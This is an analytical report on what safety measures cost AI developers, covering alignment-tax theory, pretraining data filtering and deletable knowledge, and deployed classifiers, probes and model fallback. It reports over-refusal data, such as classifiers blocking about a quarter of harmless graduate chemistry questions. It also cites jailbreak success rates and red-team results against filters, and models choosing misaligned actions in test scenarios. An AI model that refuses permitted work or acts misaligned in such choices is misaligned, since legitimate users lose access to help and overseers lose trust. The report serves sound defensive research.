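Checking tasks one by one can also mislead. Suppose the directions for safety, arithmetic and translation lie in one plane, with arithmetic at 90° to safety and translation at 60° to safety and 30° to arithmetic. Separately, arithmetic has a tax rate of 0 and translation has a rate of 0.25. But together the two tasks span the plane, including the safety direction, so their joint rate is 1 and any safety gain changes at least one of them.

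### When two safety goals conflict

Young extends the theory to developers who want to improve two safety properties at once, such as harmlessness and honesty. Surprisingly, the extended theory predicts that if a capability helps one property and hurts the other, holding that capability fixed should improve the trade-off between them.

Suppose the two safety directions are at right angles, with cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 to the capability, and *B* = 1. With no constraint, the developer can gain 1 on either property alone or 0.71 on both together. With the capability held fixed, the maximum for either alone falls to 0.8, while the joint gain stays at 0.71. The joint gain therefore rises from 71% to 88% of what is possible for each property alone. Young's result is about this percentage. A constraint cannot increase the amount of safety, because it only removes options. For a developer who wanted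 both properties equally, holding the capability fixed did not reduce the gain here, even though each property had a tax rate of 0.36 by itself.

### What shrinks as models grow?

Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions. Their directions therefore can't all be at right angles, and some unrelated features overlap simply because space is short. Young uses this to split the tax rate into two parts:

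τ = τ₀ + *R*(*d*)

The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from the data and would remain in a representation of any size. The other part, *R*(*d*), comes from crowding. If unrelated features point in random directions, *R*(*d*) is on average *m*/*d*, where *m* is the number of protected capabilities unrelated to safety. With 40 such capabilities, it is 0.01 in 4,000 dimensions and 0.005 in 8,000. If *m* also grows with model size, *R*(*d*) still shrinks as long as *m* grows more slowly than *d*, but it stays the same if they grow in proportion.

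Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to shrink with size, and the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry to last. A persuasive writer and a manipulative one both need to model the reader's beliefs and anticipate objections, so the overlap may lie in the task itself. Researchers could test this by training a family of models with increasing *d* and measuring each task's tax rate at every size. The overlap would be incidental if the rate kept falling, and intrinsic if it leveled off above zero.

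This test would be harder than it looks. With random directions, the expected tax rate for a single unrelated task is 1/*d*, or 0.00025 in 4,000 dimensions. An overlap that small could easily be smaller than the error in estimating the directions, and it would raise the capability as often as lower it. A curve that levels off wouldn't establish a conflict either, because the angle between safety and the task might be 60° rather than 120°.

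Benchmark losses are a poor substitute for measured angles, because real training may fall well short of the frontier. For example, most of InstructGPT's loss in translation disappeared when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the training, so that part of the loss came from the training method.

### Angles in real models

Young notes that the theory fits several earlier results, including Huang and colleagues' finding that reasoning suffers most and the results for weight averaging, low-rank training and NSPO. But Young does not count these results as evidence for the theory, because any theory with an adjustable degree of conflict would fit them too.

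*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. It studies the reverse problem, in which training on harmless reasoning examples makes a model less safe. The researchers found a safety direction in each layer of two Qwen2.5 models by comparing the model's representations of refusals and compliant answers to 520 harmful requests. They found a reasoning direction by comparing its representations of correct solutions and its own wrong ones. The table gives the cosine between the two directions, followed in brackets by its square, which corresponds to τ.

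| Model | First layer | Average where the model decides whether to refuse | Most negative layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +0.47 (0.22) | −0.13 (0.02) | −0.23 (0.05) |
| 7 billion | +0.26 (0.07) | −0.13 (0.02) | −0.75 (0.56) |

The sign changes with depth in both models. In the smaller one, the first layer has the highest tax rate, even though safety and reasoning agree there. A developer who looked only at τ would mistake that layer for the worst conflict.

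Looking at a single layer may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues tried to preserve safety by penalising movement along the safety direction during reasoning training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a penalty on five layers reduced the rate of harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%, just below the rate before reasoning training. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a penalty on seven layers stopped the movement in those layers, but it continued in others, and safety did not recover until the penalty covered fourteen.

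These angles are rough estimates. The correct solutions came mostly from people and the wrong ones from the model, so the "reasoning" direction may partly reflect writing style. Every refusal used the same stock wording, as the researchers acknowledge. They also measured angles only in the two models that became less safe. The same kind of training did not increase harmful answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. Measuring angles in those models too would have shown whether the angles predict which models become less safe.

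The evidence better supports the idea that each task has its own tax. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) applied preference training to a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on three tasks. Scores for extracting information changed by less than 5 points in either direction, producing structured data got slightly worse, and routing got much worse. Some of the routing damage came from formatting errors that appeared and then subsided as training continued. Such temporary damage doesn't fit a theory in which capability changes in proportion to the shift.

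### Is there a safety direction at all?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give reasons to doubt the assumption behind the theory. In five small Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which alignment had changed each model's parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the resulting change that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, this should have reduced harmful behaviour without affecting mathematical performance. Instead, both declined together, and mathematical performance declined faster than when the researchers removed random directions.

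They also found that, in the models' internal activity, two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with ordinary mathematics questions.

Overlap alone doesn't refute Young's theory, which simply assigns it a high τ. But τ has no meaning if safety has no direction of its own. This could be reconciled with the research on refusal if refusing has a direction but safety as a whole does not. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that safety in general is a filter added at the end. A low tax measured against a refusal direction would then apply only to refusal. Young concedes that the theory takes the safety direction as given and can't be used to check whether it is the right one.

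### Right angles may not last

Young's equations describe small shifts from the starting model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that two goals that begin at right angles can come into conflict over a longer training run. They don't discuss Young's theory, but their argument is relevant to its most hopeful case, in which the goals are at right angles.

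A simplified model with two parameters, *x* and *y*, shows how the cost can arise. Suppose that only *y* affects the ability a developer wants to protect, and that training at first pushes only *x*. A first-order theory predicts no cost. But if training also pushes *y* with strength γ*x* as *x* grows, then after time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about γ*t*²/2. If the protected ability falls by λ*y*²/2, the loss is about λγ²*t*⁴/8, so training for twice as long causes sixteen times the loss.

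Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law for early training. The damage follows only if the protected ability depends on a few sensitive directions, the new training starts at right angles to them, and the curvature of the training loss bends the training path towards them, though the paper calls the damage inevitable. They study safety lost during ordinary fine-tuning, but the same mathematics should apply to capability lost during safety training. OGPSA recalculates its protected directions every few steps, which should prevent some of this drift.

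They also assume that the starting model is already as good as it can be at the protected skill. Near such a peak, a small step either way along any sensitive direction makes the skill worse, so a negative tax is impossible. *The Geometry of Forgetting* uses the same kind of formula to calculate how much performance on a new task a developer must give up to keep a model aligned. Young assumes a slope instead of a peak, so if a step in one direction lowers capability, the opposite step raises it. A slope seems to describe a base model better, because the model has plenty to gain from learning to follow instructions. A peak is closer to the truth for a finished reasoning model that its developer has already trained hard on mathematics.

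### The case of chemistry

Young's example of a lasting tax is advanced chemistry, where legitimate work requires the same knowledge as making dangerous compounds. This is a good argument that removing the knowledge would make a model worse at legitimate work, but a weaker argument about refusals, because a model can keep the knowledge and decline to use it for certain requests. Young's theory can't represent this well because it averages the different shifts that training causes on different prompts into one. Young acknowledges this simplification and adds that distinguishing homework from weapons work may require more than one safety direction.

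A model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones can refuse only the harmful ones with little loss. But sometimes a student and a poisoner send exactly the same question. However the model represents requests internally, it must then either refuse the student or help the poisoner, unless it has information from outside the prompt, such as proof of who is asking.

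## What does it cost to build safety into pretraining?

A model that never learned how to make a poison can't explain it, however users word the request. Developers can aim for this by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text, or by confining what a model learns from it to parameters they can delete afterwards. They can also add text in which AI systems behave well, which affects how the model acts more than what it knows. In experiments on small models, all three methods added at most a few percent to training compute. The bigger drawbacks are lost knowledge in neighbouring subjects and the risk of finding a mistake only after an expensive training run.

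### The price of running a filter

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text, often words or parts of words).

The filter has two stages. A keyword search keeps every document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which is more than 90% of documents. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and remove every document with two or more of the terms.

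The full filter took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. Making labelled examples and training the classifier took about 0.58%, and running the classifier over the text took about 0.25%. The developer does the first part once and repeats the second only when it collects new text. Filtering for ten models of this size would therefore add about 0.3% to the compute for each model if each had fresh text, or 0.08% if they shared the same filtered text. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, the company reused existing filtering for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material.

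Filtering also takes a smaller percentage of training compute as models grow, because filtering compute scales with the amount of text, while training compute scales with the amount of text times the number of parameters. If the same filter is still good enough, the percentage for a model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would be a tenth as large.

These figures count arithmetic operations on graphics chips and leave out idle time and the keyword search. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* gives about 20,000 chip-hours for training a model of the same size on the same amount of text. If the run reserved all 80 chips throughout, it took up about 14% as many chip-hours as training would have. Most of that time must have gone to waiting or to work other than running the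 classifier, so better engineering could presumably remove much of it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, calls computational cost the main limitation of safety training and data curation. That is right for anyone who doesn't already plan to pretrain a model, because using a data filter requires a whole training run. A developer who already plans to pretrain needs only about 1% more compute.

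### What disappears with the filtered text

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The "no options" version doesn't show the model the possible answers side by side, which makes guessing harder, though chance is 25% on both versions. The final stage of training used 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

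| Filter | Weapons stand-in (%) | Weapons stand-in, no options (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

When questions came without multiple-choice answers, the filtered models scored little better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added later withstood.

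Two of the filters seem to have a negative tax on the general tests, almost entirely because of Lambada, the missing-word test, where one model rose from 47% to 54%. Averaged over the other three tests, all four models score within a point of each other. Since each row describes a single trained model, the safest reading is that filtering had no clear effect on general ability, except perhaps for the 1.7-point drop on MMLU with the keyword-only filter. That filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* puts the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering at 44%, meaning that more than half of what it flagged was not dangerous.

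Anthropic obtained a smaller safety gain by filtering information about CBRN weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would again score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. At the threshold they chose, the model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

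Both studies kept the amount of training text constant. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the documents that remained after filtering, and Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool. Neither study measured how filtering would affect a developer that has already used all the good text it can find and has nothing equally good to replace what it removes.

### Removing words instead of documents

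A filter can spare more legitimate knowledge if it removes only the dangerous passages of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, with medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the related subject to preserve. They used a classifier to label individual tokens, then excluded the medical tokens from the training loss and, in one variant, also replaced them with a blank marker. At equal loss on medical text, these models had lower loss on biology than models trained with whole documents removed.

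The best evidence so far on how filtering works at different scales comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered data needed about a thirtieth of the compute to match the document-filtered model's loss on medical text, and less than 1/7,000 to match the token-filtered model's. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

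The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the trend. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. The estimate therefore seems to depend on extending the ordinary models' curve to far less compute than the smallest model used.

*Beyond Data Filtering* argues that larger models will need more accurate filters because they learn more from each example and so may pick up a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and even poor classifiers worked well with enough pretraining compute if they removed more text. But frontier models are far larger, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the question as open. Developers could help answer it, but their published documentation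 often omits how much text they filtered and how much compute the filtering used.

### Knowledge that can be deleted

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, keeps the dangerous text in the training data but controls where the model stores what it learns. The researchers reserve a small group of parameters in each layer for the unwanted subject. Each passage of text normally produces a gradient for every parameter. For a passage labelled as dangerous, SGTM changes the gradient like this:

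(*g*_general, *g*_reserved) → (0, *g*_reserved)

so that only the reserved parameters learn from it. For some passages labelled as safe, training switches the reserved parameters off, which teaches the model to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network as usual. Afterwards, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, although it had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Once the reserved parameters start to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those parameters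 too. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They converted the loss on each group of subjects into a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well.

| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | Other subjects (%) |
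|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Filter out biology and the neighbouring subjects | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

A high penalty is intended for biology but unwanted for other subjects. Making up for SGTM's 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects would take roughly 61% more compute (1/0.62 ≈ 1.61), and making up for the strict filter's 67% penalty would take about three times the original compute.

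SGTM's tax on other subjects is 5% in this calculation (the paper also gives it as 6%), while the filters appear to have a negative tax. The filters' gain comes at least partly from training on more articles about other subjects, which replaced the deleted ones because the experiment's budget was fixed. But biology made up only 3.7% of the text, so replacing it should be worth about 4% more compute, not 10%. Either the model benefits in some other way from not learning biology, or the conversion is off by several percentage points, in which case SGTM's 5% is equally uncertain.

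The narrow filter is also the realistic alternative for a developer. Compared with it, SGTM needs about 16% more compute to do equally well on other subjects (1.10/0.95 ≈ 1.16) and does much worse on those close to biology. SGTM removes biology more thoroughly, but retraining the SGTM model in biology took only slightly more text than retraining the filtered one (92 million tokens against 85 million). SGTM looks most useful where labels are poor and a filter would miss a lot.

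SGTM can also produce two models from one training run, a full version for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and a restricted one for everyone else. The standard settings work poorly for this because the model has an 85% penalty on biology even before the deletion. With looser masking, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. Trusted users would still get a model weaker at biology than ordinary training produces, but the developer would avoid paying for a second run.

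### Adding good examples

Filtering pretraining data appears to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs particular facts, found in few documents, to help with a weapon, but needs no such facts to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

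*Alignment Pretraining* compared two ways of improving a model's behaviour, removing bad examples and adding good ones. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on ordinary text, on text with most discussion of AI removed, and on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model chooses whether its successor will be loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

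Models trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding good examples lowered it to 9%. On 1,503 scenarios for which nobody had written matching documents, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%, so the model had not merely memorised the right answers. The difference persisted after the models received identical fine-tuning and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, with rates of 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one with good examples. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and these models were too weak to be tested on long tasks.

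The invented documents made the training text about 1% longer. Writing all 5.5 billion tokens of them with a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest open one the researchers used, would have added roughly another 1% in compute. Developers can reduce both the extra text and the compute needed to write it by adding the documents late. Training a finished base model on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from the invented documents, gave a misalignment rate of 15% after fine-tuning, compared with 13% when the documents were present throughout.

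The effect on capability is less reassuring than the paper's description of a "minimal safety tax":

| Test | Ordinary text (%) | Good examples throughout (%) | Good examples at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 63 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| MMLU | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 61 |
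| Average of seven tests | 49 | 45 | 47 |

Each PIQA question has two answer choices, so a fall from 66% to 55% removes about two thirds of the model's margin over guessing. Adding the documents late prevented most of the losses in science and common sense but lowered the MMLU score by six points. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind. They also note that the creators of the ordinary text had tuned it to raise scores on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything might lower them.

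The paper also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing process. Adding documents requires no new training algorithm, model design or filter. SGTM changes how the network learns from each labelled passage, so a developer would have to make new training code work reliably across a very large run. That work is part of the development tax, though nobody has measured it. Large developers have at least taken an interest in adding documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites related work that OpenAI and Anthropic published in spring 2026.

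### Finding mistakes before the large run

A developer can repeat a failed fine-tuning run fairly cheaply, but correcting the pretraining text may mean training the whole model again. Cheap tests beforehand are therefore valuable, though their results can be misleading. Chen and colleagues first compared their filtering classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best but was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second step after a smaller classifier. Models pretrained on the resulting text did slightly better on dangerous questions than models trained with no filter at all. Only by pretraining models did the researchers discover that the smaller classifier worked better alone.

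Small pretraining runs are also limited because small models know too little to be tested directly. Rathi and Radford could use exam questions only on their largest models. The smaller ones did too badly even without filtering, so for those they had to rely on loss. They also used medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects. A developer planning a frontier model therefore has to extrapolate from medicine to those subjects as well as from small models to large ones.

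If a filter removes too much, the developer can teach the model the missing subject later, but *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that this may work less well than including the subject in pretraining. For models that run on the developer's own computers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest the cheaper remedy of giving trusted users access to a database of the missing material. Their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An attacker who has the right documents can likewise put them in an open-weight model's prompt.

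## What do the filters around a deployed model cost?

A developer can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. The filter is usually a classifier, a second and generally smaller model that scores how likely each request or answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold the developer has chosen, the system blocks the answer. The original model's parameters don't change, so it keeps its abilities on everything the filter lets through. The tax is the compute the classifier uses, the delay it adds for users, and over-refusal, and all three recur for as long as the model is in use.

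*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) measures delay as the average response time with the defences minus the average without them. This average can be small even when some requests take much longer. If a slow check takes two seconds and 5% of requests need it, the average delay is a tenth of a second, but each of those requests is delayed by two seconds.

A developer can avoid most of the wait by checking an answer while the model writes it. The classifier updates its score after each token and stops the answer when the score passes the threshold. The user may already have read something harmful by then. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's filters on 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks and found that the classifier stopped the answer too late in 117 cases, or 1.17%.

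### A million requests a day

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are legitimate. Suppose a service receives one million legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones a day. If its filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate requests and catches 95 of the harmful ones, then 1,000 of the 1,095 blocked requests, or 91%, are mistakes. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about 0.01% of legitimate requests.

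The developer can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, but the filter will then miss more harmful requests. Reducing both kinds of error requires a more accurate classifier, which is usually larger and more expensive.

### Anthropic's first filters

Anthropic bases its filters on a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to permit and forbid. Language models write example requests and answers for each item, and Anthropic trains the filters, which are classifiers, on these examples. The 2025 system had two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer.

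The prototype was built to be hard to defeat and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In the example above, that would be 440,000 legitimate requests a day. A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 requests in a million. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

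These results come from two different systems. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers to attack the prototype. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The lower-overhead version faced only automated attacks and covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of CBRN topics, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38-point figure is also uncertain because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

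The compute figure is an estimate from list prices. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average request was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. The classifiers read all of this once and write almost nothing. If *N* and *M* are the lengths of the request and the answer, *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ the guarded model's prices for input and output tokens, and *q* the classifiers' price for input tokens, the added cost is roughly

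*q*(*N* + *M*)/(*p*ᵢ*N* + *p*ₒ*M*)

If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, this comes to about 0.9*q*/*p*ᵢ. The percentage therefore depends mostly on the price of the classifiers relative to the model they guard. The same classifiers would add less than 5% to the cost of a model five times as expensive.

### False alarms in chemistry

An average false-alarm rate over all traffic doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Sharma and colleagues ran the improved classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two benchmarks. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the school- and university-level questions from MMLU and 26% of the graduate-level questions from GPQA. On chemistry conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, the model itself refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

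If 1,000 of the million daily requests were as advanced as GPQA's chemistry questions, the filter would block about 260 of them. That would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but the chemists who sent those requests would have about a quarter of them blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers produced fewer false alarms on these questions at the same level of protection, so a developer can reduce them by using more compute.

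### What made the next generation cheaper?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive changes to Anthropic's filters. The first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that judges each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. This improved protection but used 50% more compute.

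They then built a cascade of two classifiers. The first uses little compute and screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to the second, which uses more compute and makes the decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each one only triggers a second check. If the first check uses *c*₁ units of compute, the second uses *c*₂, and a share *e* of traffic goes on to the second, the average compute used is *c*₁ + *ec*₂.

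In the third version, the first check is a probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

*P*(harm) = σ(**w**·**x** + *b*)

Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already calculates its activations, so the probe adds only this sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

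A single odd word can make a probe's score jump, so the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens during training and used a similar running average in operation. They also found that the probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the final decision combines both scores.

| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation (%) | Production requests refused (%) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts (number found) |
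|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073 | 19 (13) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 | 9 (2) |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036 | 9 (5) |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050 | 5 (1) |

A newer classifier model and better engineering produced most of the first big reduction in compute, from 150 to 27.8. They brought it down to 50, and the cascade cut it from there to 27.8. The first check still had to read everything, and it used about 77% of the remaining compute.

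With the probe, that first check used almost no compute. The second check had accounted for the other 23%, or 6.4 of the 27.8. The probe also sent only 5.5% of traffic to the second check, down from about 10%, which would reduce the second check's compute to about 6.4 × 0.55 = 3.5, the compute reported for the final system.

Cunningham and colleagues' headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, and the saving over the previous generation is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The 23.7% figure from 2025 was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which takes less compute to run, so comparing the two percentages could overstate the improvement.

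Refusals fell by about a third in a like-for-like comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the previous-generation system in the newer study refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses more requests than either of the two versions before it. This may be partly because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, as the researchers noticed, although a different threshold could have the same effect.

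The evidence on protection is also weaker than the rates suggest. Testers found only one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results support the claim that the final system is at least roughly as strong as the older one at a small fraction of the compute, but they are weaker evidence that it is stronger.

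### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models prompted to do the same job. Running a second, equally capable model over all traffic could double the cost of the service. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

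| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding requests (%) | False alarms, harmless security requests (%) | Missed attacks, short prompts (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 2.21 |
| Probe the researchers selected | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 2.64 |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 6.18 |

The weighted error also includes tests on longer prompts and conversations. Flash and Pro have the lowest errors here, although Kramár and colleagues write in places that their best probes outperform the language models. Their more cautious description, that the probes are comparable at a fraction of the cost, fits the results better.

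A cascade, which accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model, had lower error than either kind of classifier alone. One cascade had lower error than Flash while using about a fiftieth of the compute. The researchers also report an improvement from sending 8% of requests to Flash. These are presumably different settings, because checking 8% of requests would take about a twelfth of the compute needed to check them all, if those requests were of average length. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in compute is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

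Probes also have development costs. Those trained on short prompts often did badly on very long ones, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The researchers got most of the benefit at a lower cost by changing how the probe combines its scores from different parts of the text. Because a probe reads a specific model's activations, a developer will generally have to train and test a new probe for each model release.

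OpenAI has also used a cascade. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how developers screen traffic, OpenAI checked all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse. A fast classifier identified the topic, and a reasoning model then decided whether the user could see the response. If the classifier checks only whether a request is about biology, biologists' harmless requests all go to the reasoning model too, which uses more compute. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. It acknowledged a "significant compute cost", but the passage that *Exstill* cites doesn't quantify it.

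### What happens to a blocked request?

A system can refuse a request it flags, as the public version of GPT-6 Astra does with advanced cyber requests. Anthropic's recent models can instead "fall back", meaning a less capable model answers the request. The loss to the user is then the difference in quality between the two models.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the rules for Claude Opus 5.5:

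| What the classifier flags | What happens |
|---|---|
| Higher-risk security work, such as penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology or toxicology | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | The system blocks the request |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback to the less capable model even if the user's message is harmless. Claude tells the user about the switch, and the less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. One flagged passage can therefore lower the quality of later answers on other subjects. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged conversation pauses instead. Developers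 who use Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

### Can benchmark scores show the loss?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, listed Claude Opus 5.5 "with fallback" in September 2026. The company had explained the practice in June, when it tested Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but more filters. Artificial Analysis (2026) let Anthropic's system send flagged questions to Opus 4.8 and counted the answers towards Fable's score. By the same convention, the Opus 5.5 score includes answers from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 to the questions that the filters flagged.

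On its own, such a score can't show how much the filters lower performance; it has to be compared with the same model's score without them. Mythos 5 would have been close to the right baseline for Fable 5, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent evaluators could not test it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* scores Fable 5.1 "with default fallback" at 53 points and Opus 5 at 51, but these are different models, so the gap doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have scored without its filters.

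A rough estimate is possible for one test. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and Opus 4.8 scored about 46%. The filters sent 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8. If those questions were of average difficulty for both models, and *x* is the score Fable would have had alone, then

0.91*x* + 0.09 × 46 = 53

so *x* is about 53.7 and fallback cost 0.7 points. An evaluator who counted every flagged question as a failure would have given Fable about 49%, a loss of nearly five points. The flagged questions were mostly scientific, where the gap between the models may be larger or smaller than average, so the 0.7 is only a guide.

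These evaluators had to choose between measuring the model's own ability and measuring what a customer would get. The customer's experience matters more for judging the tax, but it depends on the customer's work. Anthropic said that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, while Artificial Analysis recorded it in about 8% of its test tasks. A virologist could encounter it far more often than either rate.

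### Who bears the cost?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It accepted a very high rate of false alarms rather than hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while researchers improved the filters. In Leike's terms, Anthropic avoided a time-to-deployment tax by imposing a performance tax on one group of users.

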